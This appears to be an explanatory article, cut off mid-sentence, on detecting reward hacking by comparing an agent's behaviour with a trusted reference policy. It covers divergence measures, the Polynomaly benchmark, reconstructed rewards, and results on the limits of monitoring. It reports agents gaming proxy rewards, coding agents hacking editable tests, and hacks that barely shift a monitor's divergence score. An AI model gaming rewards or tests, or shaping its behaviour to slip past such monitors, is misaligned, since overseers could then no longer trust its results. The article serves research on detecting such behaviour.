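# Can a trusted policy judge another agent's behaviour when their world models differ?

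## What it means to judge an agent by a trusted policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Designers seldom have a scoring rule that captures exactly what they want, so they write or learn one that comes close, and agents sometimes find ways to score well under it while doing the job badly. One proposal for catching such agents is to compare them with a second program that people already trust, and to treat a large difference in behaviour as a warning. Nobody then has to work out what a good outcome looks like in each new situation, but the trusted program has to give sensible answers in situations that the agent picked.

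### A cleaning robot and its rewards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot's policy gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation, or state, $s$. Facing a coffee spill, for example, the robot might mop with probability 0.9 and fetch a cloth with probability 0.1. The designers want a clean office, so the true reward would measure how clean the office really is. They can't give the robot this reward because it sees the office only through a camera. They might instead use a proxy reward that increases as the camera shows fewer messes, but the robot could then get the maximum reward by blocking its camera.

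*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy with poor results under the true reward. In one example, the owner of a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both measures, while one that cleans only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so training on the proxy favours the worse robot. The paper's formal test is whether the two rewards rank any pair of policies in opposite order. If policies may randomise freely, such a pair always exists unless both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

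*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking more narrowly, as when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than a chosen base policy. If the base policy is also the trusted one, an agent that behaves exactly like it gets the same true reward, so it can't be hacking. The definition would then settle whether agreement with the trusted policy is good evidence that an agent isn't hacking before anyone looked at an agent. The broader definition from Skalse and colleagues leaves that question open, so it is the one to use here.

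The robot also has a world model, which is what it takes to be true about the current state and the effects of its actions. Amodei and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can go wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which includes cases of reward hacking. Or the objective may be right, so that an agent with perfect beliefs would behave well, but this agent's data or model isn't good enough. A bystander who sees the robot do something odd can't easily tell which has happened.

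An ontology is the set of concepts in which a world model describes the world. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash the office's animals with soap. If its concepts are floor, furniture and dirt, it has to file the dog under one of them, and more accurate beliefs about floors won't help. (The word has another use in this literature. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call a proxy "ontological" when it captures the same idea through a different quantity, such as average speed in place of commuting time. That is a property of the reward and has nothing to do with the agent's concepts.)

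### The comparison, step by step

Pan and colleagues note that in applications such as traffic control, designers may observe the true reward only occasionally or never, so they framed finding reward hacking as a detection task. Their detector receives a trusted policy, defined as "one verified by humans to have acceptable (but not maximal) reward", and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. They tested this on simulated traffic and a simulated epidemic. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) still lists the lack of automated detection among the weaknesses of existing ways to evaluate reward hacking.

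With the trusted policy as the reference, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the untrusted agent in its environment and record the states it passes through.
2. At each recorded state, or every few steps, take the agent's probabilities over actions and compute the reference policy's probabilities in that same state.
3. Express the gap between the two sets of probabilities as one number, a divergence.
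4. Combine the numbers from the whole run into a score, for instance their mean, or the range from smallest to largest.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The reference policy never controls anything in this procedure. It only outputs what it would have done in each situation the agent reaches. If these outputs differ a lot from what the agent does, Pan and colleagues take that as a sign of what they call "possible" reward hacking.

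Detectors of this kind can flag an agent that isn't hacking (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that is (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, which is tolerable as long as hacking agents mostly score higher than the rest.

Developers also make this comparison during training. When they tune language models on human preferences, they commonly penalise the model for moving away from a reference model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how they also use the size of that move as a monitoring signal.

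### Divergence, occupancy and support

The usual number in that last setting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $P$ holds the agent's action probabilities in some state and $Q$ the reference's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

In a given state, the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the reference policy is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the reference's, averaged over the actions the agent chooses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) explains the divergence more intuitively, as a measure of how likely the observed behaviour would be, on average, if the reference policy had produced it. At zero, the two policies are identical in that state, and each further nat divides the average likelihood by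 about 2.7. Swapping the two policies generally changes the result. Under the convention in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the divergence is infinite if the agent gives some probability to an action to which the reference gives none. Pan and colleagues used two measures related to KL divergence that stay finite in that case.

KL divergence, used this way, compares choices within a state. How often the agent gets into that state is a separate matter, and the occupancy measure describes it. In a form equivalent to the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, it is

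$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} w_t \, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s \text{ and } a \text{ at step } t), \qquad w_t = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t,$$

where $t$ counts the steps from 0, $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at that step, and $w_t$ is the step's weight. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the first step has weight 0.1, the next 0.09, the one after that 0.081, and all the weights add up to 1. So the occupancy measure says what share of its (discounted) time a policy spends in each state doing each thing. The policy's average reward follows directly from it:

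$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same under every reward function of this form, true or proxy.

The support of a policy is the set of states and actions that it reaches at all:

$$\mathrm{supp}(\mu_\pi) = \{(s,a) : \mu_\pi(s,a) > 0\}.$$

The agent stays within the reference's support if $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a) = 0$ implies $\mu_\pi(s,a) = 0$, meaning that the agent only takes actions in states where the reference sometimes takes the same actions. Laidlaw and colleagues need this condition for their guarantee about true reward. If the agent leaves the support by reaching a state the reference never visits, a neural network reference policy will still return probabilities, because it does so for any input, but nobody has observed how it acts in that state.

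### Two drivers and a bridge

Suppose two drivers come to a fork and want the same thing. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 if it is open and −100 if it is broken, and the long road is worth 5 either way. The reference driver believes with probability 0.8 that the bridge is broken, so for that driver the bridge is worth

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-100) = -78,$$

and the long road is the obvious choice. The agent knows that the bridge is open, and for the agent it is a choice between 10 and 5.

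Let each driver take the preferred route 95% of the time. At the fork the divergence of the agent from the reference is

$$0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.95} = 0.9 \ln 19 \approx 2.65 \text{ nats}.$$

In Shlens's terms, a long record of the agent's trips would be about 14 times less likely per trip if the reference had been driving. Any threshold low enough to be useful would probably flag a gap this large, even though neither the agent nor the reference is hacking. The agent averages 9.75 in true reward, compared with 5.25 for the reference.

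The divergence of 2.65 nats also depends little on how far apart the drivers' beliefs are. The two routes are worth the same to a driver who puts the chance of a broken bridge at 1 in 22, about 4.5%, so a driver who puts it at 4% prefers the bridge and one who puts it at 5% prefers the long road. If both still follow their preference 95% of the time, this one-point difference in belief produces the same 2.65 nats as the difference between 0 and 80%. The divergence depends much more on how firmly the drivers follow their preferences. If they do so 99% of the time, it rises to about 4.5 nats, and if the reference never took the bridge, it would be infinite, even though the drivers' beliefs and the stakes stayed the same.

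A third driver also knows that the bridge is open. A faulty sensor on the long road pays this driver more for every pass than the bridge is worth, and the driver's training counted the payment as reward. Cases like this are ordinary enough that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes, among its examples of reward hacking, a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. The third driver takes the long road 95% of the time, the same rate as the reference.

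| Driver | Belief that the bridge is broken | Reward the driver pursues | Preferred route | Divergence from the reference | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.8 | true | long road | 0 | 5.25 |
| Informed agent | 0 | true | bridge | 2.65 nats | 9.75 |
| Sensor-paid agent | 0 | faulty sensor | long road | 0 | 5.25 |

The sensor-paid driver is hacking by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the proxy ranks the long road above the bridge, the true reward ranks the bridge above the long road, and the driver follows the proxy, giving up almost half of the available reward. It isn't hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the driver does no worse than the reference. But the driver matches the reference only by luck. If the same faulty sensor were on a bridge that really was broken, and the payment were high enough, this driver would choose the bridge.

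Moving the threshold doesn't help because the score ranks the agents in the wrong order, with the innocent agent at 2.65 and the hacking agent at 0.

### Where a difference can come from

Designers want the alarm to go off when an agent's goals differ from the trusted policy's. In the bridge example, the goals were identical and the alarm went off because the beliefs differed.

An agent may also depart from the trusted policy because it is more skilled. Pan and colleagues define the trusted policy as acceptable but not maximal, so an agent that does better has to depart from it somewhere. A driver who can handle a snowed-in mountain pass will sometimes take it, while a weaker driver with the same goals and information stays away. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where keeping an agent close to a reference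 policy limits how well it can do unless the reference is good enough, and loosening that constraint gives it room to exploit the proxy reward.

The two world models may also use different concepts. Suppose the reference driver's map marks bridges only as open or closed, while the agent's map gives weight limits. The agent may know that a light car can safely cross a bridge that is closed to lorries, but the reference driver cannot express this by assigning a probability to "closed". Concepts also affect what counts as a difference. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the state is represented. Mismatched concepts are harder to repair than mismatched beliefs because there may be no single belief to correct.

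Goals, beliefs, skill and concepts all affect the same number, so you can't tell from the number alone which of them produced it. Wang and colleagues similarly object that KL divergence in language models combines probability ratios into one figure and so treats every kind of departure alike. They add that a model can hack its reward with little change in the overall divergence. Picking up a flattering tone, for example, may raise its proxy reward while hardly affecting that figure. Averaging can likewise hide a driver's large departure from the reference. A driver that copies the reference at 99 forks and departs from it by 2.65 nats at the hundredth has a mean of 0.0265 nats but a range of 2.65, which is a reason to compute both.

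Differences can also cancel. The sensor-paid driver differs from the reference in goals and in beliefs, and the result is perfect agreement.

### Two claims, and what an oracle would need

The proposal assumes that divergence from the trusted policy indicates hacking and that agreement indicates its absence. The bridge example contains a counterexample to each claim, so neither holds without exception. Divergence can still be evidence of hacking, to the extent that hacking agents diverge more often than innocent ones do. The size of that difference depends on the agents, the trusted policy and the environment, so somebody has to measure it.

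One claim can also be much more reliable than the other. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents are hacking, and that the alarm goes off for 8 of them and for 18 of the 90 innocent agents. Only 8 of the 26 alarms are right, about 31%, while 2 of the 74 agents that raise no alarm are hacking, under 3%. In this example, agreement is fairly reassuring and divergence is mostly a reason to look closer. Agreement would no longer be reassuring if the hackers tended to imitate the reference.

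Calling the reference an oracle is a much stronger claim than this, because an oracle would have to return the correct verdict in every state the agent reaches. It would have to know whether the bridge is open. The reference driver's wrong belief about the bridge caused both the false alarm and the miss. If the driver knew the bridge was open, it would cross, and both errors would disappear, because the informed agent would have a divergence of zero and the sensor-paid agent would have a divergence of 2.65 nats.

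The usual grounds for trusting a reference policy don't extend that far. People trust it because it earned acceptable true reward when it was in control, and by the formula for $J$, that reward is a sum over states and actions weighted by its own occupancy measure. States it never visits have zero weight, so the actions it would choose there could be excellent or absurd without changing the reward. Even among the states it does visit, it can choose badly in one and still earn an acceptable average reward.

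Amodei and colleagues came close to this point when they proposed trusted policy oversight, an early relative of the method. It requires a trusted policy and a model of the environment, and a learning agent may explore only through actions from which the model predicts the trusted policy could recover. A robot helicopter may dive towards the ground, for example, if the trusted policy could pull out in time. If the model places the ground ten metres too low, the method could allow a dive that ends in a crash.

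## Detecting reward hacking in traffic and epidemic simulators

A single invented example, such as the bridge, can show that divergence sometimes misleads, but measuring how often requires a collection of agents whose true reward is known. Pan and colleagues built such a collection, Polynomaly, for their detection task. It contains 74 policies from traffic and COVID simulators, each labelled acceptable or problematic.

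### Cars that never merge and restrictions that come early

In the merging task, cars on an on-ramp have to join a busy road. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained policy controls the others. The policy sets the acceleration of each car it controls, based on the position and speed of that car and its neighbours in front and behind. The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration, and one proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of the traffic.

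Under this proxy, small networks learn to merge, which slightly slows the cars on the main road. Larger networks learn to stop their cars on the ramp, so traffic on the main road flows undisturbed. Because the main road carries far more cars than the ramp, the average speed goes up. But the average commute gets longer because the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

Two more proxies apply to the same road. One gives the terms of the true reward the wrong weights, and the other measures speed only near the merge. Another task uses a highway that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one, and its proxy also uses the wrong weights.

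The COVID simulator models the spread of infection in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing on a five-stage scale. The true reward balances health, economic and political costs, but the proxy leaves out the political cost. Larger networks trained on this proxy tighten the rules earlier than smaller ones. This keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewards. But it also imposes strict rules when the public sees few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues count as politically costly.

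The epidemic hack looks a lot like foresight, because a policy that did account for political cost but had better information about hidden infections might also tighten restrictions early. Someone watching only the daily decisions would have trouble telling the two policies apart, for the same reason as with the drivers at the bridge.

Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in four environments. Five of the proxies led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those cases the drop came suddenly once the network passed a certain size. These sudden drops were hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks, so they turned to detectors that work without the true reward.

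### A small network as the reference

Each task has one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network. It has one hidden layer of four units for the merging task with the speed proxy, and two layers of 16 to 96 units each for the other tasks. Pan and colleagues chose small networks because, in their experiments, these earned reasonable true reward without hacking.

A trusted policy that is acceptable but not optimal is a realistic reference, because people who train a new agent usually have an adequate system already and want to improve on it. But the description suggests that the trusted policies here are the small networks from the earlier experiments. Those networks learned from the same proxies as the large ones and seem to have behaved well because they couldn't find the exploit, which is an awkward reason to trust them. If so, the reference and the hacking agents had the same training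 objective and differ mainly in capacity, and the detector would have to distinguish agents that use their extra capacity to hack from agents that use it to drive better.

### Two distances and two ways to combine them

To score an unknown policy, Pan and colleagues run it 5 times in the traffic simulator or 32 times in the COVID simulator. They compare its action probabilities with the reference policy's at every tenth step in traffic and every day in COVID. This gives about 27 comparisons per 270-step traffic run and 200 per COVID run.

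All these comparisons are made in states that the unknown agent's actions produced. Once it has stopped a car on the ramp, every later comparison uses the action the reference would take with a car standing there, a situation a merging policy is seldom in. The reference may well accelerate, which would be correct, but its acceptable average reward is not evidence that it will. The comparison also ignores how long the car has been standing, which distances based on the occupancy measure (covered in the next section) take into account.

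The first distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each policy's action probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

The average gives some probability to every action that either policy might take, so neither term can become infinite. The result lies between 0 and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and stays the same if the policies swap places. The second distance is the Hellinger distance, in its squared form. For a finite list of actions it is

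$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2,$$

which lies between 0 and 1. For the two drivers who follow opposite preferences 95% of the time, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.49 and the Hellinger distance 0.56. If the reference never took the bridge, the KL divergence would be infinite, but these two would only rise to 0.59 and 0.78.

A policy's score is either the mean or the range of the distances from all its runs. A rare but sharp departure, like that of the driver who departs from the reference at one fork in a hundred, shows up in the range but barely changes the mean. But a policy that always differs from the reference by the same amount has a range of zero, however large that amount is.

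### How well the detectors did

Pan and colleagues measured performance mainly by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing has 50%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic / acceptable policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
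|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 / 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 / 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 / 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 6 / 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean Jensen–Shannon detector does well on the bottleneck but no better than chance on COVID, where the range of the Hellinger distance scores 88.1%. A plausible reason is that the COVID hack consists of a few early decisions. On most days both policies would leave the rules as they are, so averaging makes the few days on which they differ count for little, while the range still reflects the largest difference. Pan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The mean did better than the range on three of the four traffic tasks,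 so a designer would need some idea of what the hack will look like before choosing a detector.

These percentages come from very few policies. COVID has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so 45.2% means that the detector ordered 19 pairs correctly and 88.1% means that it ordered 37 correctly. Random scores would order at least 37 correctly about 1% of the time, so the 88.1% is probably not luck, although it is one of fifteen results in the table. The 88.9% on the bottleneck is higher but is weaker evidence. It comes from 27 pairs with only three acceptable policies, each of which appears in a third of the pairs, and random scores would do as well about 3% of the time.

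Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of problematic policies that the detector catches. They give the best score over all thresholds, so the threshold is chosen using the labels, which can make a useless detector look decent. The mean Jensen–Shannon detector has an F-1 score of 0.706 on COVID, which corresponds to flagging 11 of the 13 policies, including 5 of the 7 acceptable ones. On merging with wrong weights, all three detectors score 0.824, the same as a detector that flags every policy.

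### What the labels and the reference leave out

One of the three authors assigned the labels by comparing each policy's true reward with that of the other policies. The benchmark excludes policies that this author found ambiguous. A working monitor can't skip borderline cases, so it would probably do worse than the table shows. Because the labels depend only on true reward, a policy that drove badly without scoring well on the proxy would also count as problematic, although it wouldn't be hacking.

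The mean detectors did worst on the two tasks whose proxies Pan and colleagues call ontological. Here "ontological" describes the reward, so the result is not evidence about agents that divide the world into different concepts. The benchmark is designed to give the agent and the reference policy the same kind of observations from the same simulator.

That similarity limits what we can learn from Polynomaly about differing world models. Each task has only one reference, so we can't see from the table how a better or worse one would change the results. The references differ between tasks, and the task with the weakest reference network has one of the weakest results, but the proxy and the policies differ too. Polynomaly also doesn't give the reference and the agent different information about the world.

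Pan and colleagues came close to such a test in a separate experiment, where they varied the amount of COVID testing in the simulator. With more testing, agents trained on the proxy earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward. Researchers could use the same simulator to measure how differing beliefs affect detection. They could train honest agents on the true reward with plentiful testing, compare them with a trusted policy trained with sparse testing, and count the false alarms.

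### When hacking is rare

In Polynomaly 38 of the 74 policies are problematic, or 51%. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, but the meaning of an alarm does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacking agents and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others, which would be better than most results in the table. If 1% of agents hack, then among 10,000 agents there are 100 that hack, and the alarm goes off for 90 of them. It also goes off for 990 of the 9,900 innocent agents. The share of alarms that are right is

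$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{1080} \approx 8.3\%.$$

A share of 1% is plausible. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents programming problems with test files that the agents could read and edit. On 145 problems with clear specifications, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each hacked in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%. All three ran models that their makers have since replaced. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the specification, the rates were 22% to 44%. The rates also depend on how hacking is defined. On another 20.7% of the clear problems, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that worked only for some inputs. Gabor and colleagues counted these shortcuts as misaligned but not as hacking.

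Other collections contain far more hacking. In *BenchShield* (2026), which covers the infrastructure for evaluating language-model agents, 314 of 456 recorded runs (69%) contained hacking. The next table applies the same hypothetical detector, with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, to each of these shares.

| Share that is hacking or problematic | Source of the share | Alarms that are right | Hacking among cases without an alarm |
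|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | assumed | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2.1% | Claude Code, Gabor and colleagues | 16% | 0.2% |
| 51% | Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues | 90% | 10% |
| 69% | *BenchShield* | 95% | 20% |

When 1% of cases are hacks, the alarms are still useful for deciding which cases to review. A reviewer who reads only the 1,080 flagged cases finds 90 of the 100 hacks with about a tenth of the work. Gabor and colleagues used automated flags this way and had people review 27 flagged solutions. But eleven out of twelve alarms are false, so an alarm alone doesn't justify punishing, retraining or shutting down an agent.

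At this share, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. Polynomaly is too small to show whether a detector achieves that. It has only seven acceptable COVID policies, so a single false alarm already gives a rate of 14%.

### Inferring the reward behind the difference

More recent methods try to identify how a policy differs from the reference. In language models, the reference is usually the model before training on human preferences. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the two models' responses in the internal representation of a reward model, the network that scores responses during training. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the earlier model's responses and flags responses from the later model that lie far outside it. It compares features that matter for the reward instead of action probabilities,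 but it still relies on the inference that an unusual response is probably a hacked one.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, go further and reconstruct a reward that would explain the change. They assume that training made each response more likely the more reward it earned. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi_E$ the model after it, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is then, up to scale,

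$$R(x,y) = \ln \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The logarithm is the same one that KL divergence averages over all responses. IR³ keeps the value for each response and looks for a pattern in the values.

The method has three steps.

1. For each prompt, collect one response from the later model and four from the earlier one, and train a network to pick out the later model's response. The score it learns to assign serves as the reconstructed reward.
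2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the first one's internal activity as a short list of active features, to split the reward into a sum of contributions. One feature might respond to restating the question, another to phrases that refuse a request.
3. Take a set of responses that people have already labelled as hacked, and mark the features that add unusually much reward on them. The combined contribution of the marked features is the hacking score of a new response.

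Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction mainly on Llama-2-7B, an older open model, which they had trained with known reward models. The reconstructed rewards ranked responses much as the real ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. In detection tests, the hacking score reached an AUROC of 0.91 for a simulated gap between the proxy and a ground-truth reward, 0.88 for needlessly long answers, and 0.86 for refusals of harmless requests. The proxy reward alone reached 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules designed for each kind of hacking reached 0.58 to 0.79. The best of these rules was the one for long answers, because length directly indicates that kind of hacking.

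These numbers are for single responses, while Polynomaly's are for whole policies, so they aren't comparable. The detection test also didn't include plain divergence from the earlier model as a baseline, so it's unclear how much the reconstruction improves on that simpler method.

The limits that Beigi and colleagues name are more serious for a monitor. IR³ works only after training has finished, and it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack. So somebody must already know what hacking looks like in that domain, and the method may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has thought of.

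A difference in beliefs would also cause errors, because the formula attributes every change in probability to reward. In the example of the two drivers, it gives the informed driver a reward of $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ for the bridge and $-2.9$ for the long road. The driver appears to have a strong preference for the bridge itself, when only its beliefs differ from the reference's. A later section discusses whether anyone can infer goals from behaviour without knowing the beliefs behind it.

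### Why the training record isn't enough

One might hope to do without the labelled examples by recording more about the training itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that for an important type of training this can't work in general. They study models that learn from a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of tests for a piece of code. The verifier accepts or rejects each response, and a hack is a response that it accepts although the response is wrong. (Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness when they note that a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.)

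The proof compares a world in which every response the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted responses are wrong. Both worlds have the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random choices. The first training step is therefore the same in both, with the same response, verdict and update, and so is every later step. The complete record is identical, including every response, probability and gradient, so any monitor that reads only this record must give the same answer in both worlds. If it raises the alarm when some accepted responses are wrong, it also raises it when all of them are correct. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, even if the monitor is randomised.

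The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of verifier errors. A monitor can still succeed on a particular task, and knowing what the task requires can exclude one of the two worlds. If the prompt asks for a sorting program and the response just lists the expected outputs of the tests, anyone who knows what sorting is can see the hack. Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and stays the same throughout training. Letting it reject correct responses wouldn't help the monitor, because both worlds would still be possible. *BenchShield* reports a related problem in practice, where the evaluation systems' own records were almost never enough to establish whether an attempted hack had affected the reward.

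A reference policy doesn't get around the proof just by being there. If it is the same in both worlds, so is the agent's divergence from it at every step. Closeness to the reference does limit how much hacking can change, however. If $p_H$ is the probability that the agent's response is a hack, $p_{H,\mathrm{ref}}$ the same probability for the reference, and $K$ the KL divergence between their responses averaged over prompts, then

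$$|p_H - p_{H,\mathrm{ref}}| \le \sqrt{K/2}.$$

With $K = 0.02$ nats the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so if the reference hacks 1% of the time, the agent hacks at most 11% of the time. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. The bound also doesn't show whether the agent hacks more or less than the reference. Moya and colleagues construct a case in which the agent prefers the correct response more strongly than the reference does, so pulling it back towards the reference's relative probabilities makes it hack more.

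The bound is reassuring only if we know that the reference policy rarely hacks, and passing the same verifier can't establish that. The trusted policies in Polynomaly meet this condition better than most, because Pan and colleagues measured their true reward in the simulator. Measuring true reward adds information missing from the agent's training record, but only about the situations where the reference ran.

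Moya and colleagues add outside information more directly, through audits that reveal whether an accepted response is correct. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits of all accepted responses also guided the training, 97.2% were correct, and auditing a random quarter gave 95.2%. The task is artificial and the audits were always correct, so labels of that quality would be harder to get for an agent that manages traffic or an epidemic.

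## Measuring the states an agent reaches instead of the actions it takes

The Polynomaly detectors compare an agent's choices with the reference's one state at a time, so an agent that differs only slightly at each step gets a low score even if those differences lead it to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which are the share of time the agent and the reference each spend taking each action in each state. From that comparison they derive a lower bound on the agent's true reward. If their assumptions hold, closeness to the reference can rule out hacking in some cases.

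### Slightly less insulin at every step

In one environment, which Laidlaw and colleagues take from Pan and colleagues, an agent sets insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues show an agent whose doses in any given state are close to the reference policy's but slightly lower. Over time, the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Comparing glucose levels therefore shows a large difference between the two policies that comparing doses would miss.

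They also prove that this problem affects almost every action-based distance, including the KL, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger measures. Their construction includes a good state and a bad state that the agent can't leave. The true reward favours the good state, while the proxy favours the bad one. The two rewards agree in the remaining states, which keeps them positively correlated overall.

Suppose the reference moves from the good state to the bad one with a probability of 1% per step and the agent with a probability of 2%, at a discount of 0.99. The KL divergence between them is about 0.004 nats in the good state and zero everywhere else, compared with 2.65 nats for the two drivers at the bridge. Yet the bad state accounts for half of the reference's discounted time in these two states and two thirds of the agent's. With smaller probabilities (0.1% and 0.2%, at a discount of 0.999), the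 divergence falls to 0.0004 nats, while the shares of time stay almost the same. So for any penalty on action differences, there is an environment in which an agent can score higher than the reference on the proxy, even after subtracting the penalty, and still earn less true reward. The environment in the proof depends on the penalty, though, so a designer who already knows the environment may still find a penalty that works there.

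Another advantage of comparing occupancy measures is that the reference no longer has to judge states that the agent chose. People get the reference's occupancy measure by running it on its own and recording the states it reaches. However, the reference then has to control the environment, or a simulator of it, for long enough to show its rare behaviour.

For a single decision, the distance between states is the same as the distance between actions, because the agent has no influence on the state in which it decides. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this applies to the usual way of training language models on human preferences, where the model gives one response to a prompt. They expect the two distances to differ once training includes multi-turn conversations or tool use. The fork at the bridge is also a single decision, so measuring states corrects neither the false alarm nor the miss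 there.

### Defining hacking by the reference

Designers usually choose a proxy because it follows their goal in the kind of behaviour they have in mind. Among cars that people drive normally, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a condition. In the states and actions of the reference policy, the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ must have a positive correlation $r$:

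$$r = \sum_{s,a} \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\; \frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}\; \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, R)}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the steps the reference takes. At $r = 1$ the two rewards differ on those steps only in scale and by a constant. States the reference never visits don't affect $r$, so the proxy may be wrong there by any amount. A policy optimised for such a proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference.

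The earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues is based on how the two rewards rank policies. It doesn't require a reasonable proxy or a minimum level of true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a good definition should exclude proxies that were never plausible. Training an agent on the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but they argue that this isn't hacking because the negative was never a good proxy.

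Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward, and the faulty sensor's reward doesn't. On the reference driver's own trips, the sensor's reward is higher for the long road and the true reward is higher for the bridge, so the correlation is −1. Their theory therefore offers no protection against the sensor's reward.

### A lower bound on the true reward

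The bound uses the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the agent and the reference:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero if the two policies spend their time identically, and it grows quickly when the agent does things that the reference rarely does. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its time on something that takes up 1% of the reference's time. This adds $0.09^2 / 0.01 = 0.81$ to the divergence. If the reference spends only 0.1% of its time on it, the contribution is 9.8. The corresponding terms in the KL divergence are 0.23 and 0.46, so KL divergence increases much less when the behaviour is rarer in the reference.

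For any agent that stays within the reference's support, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

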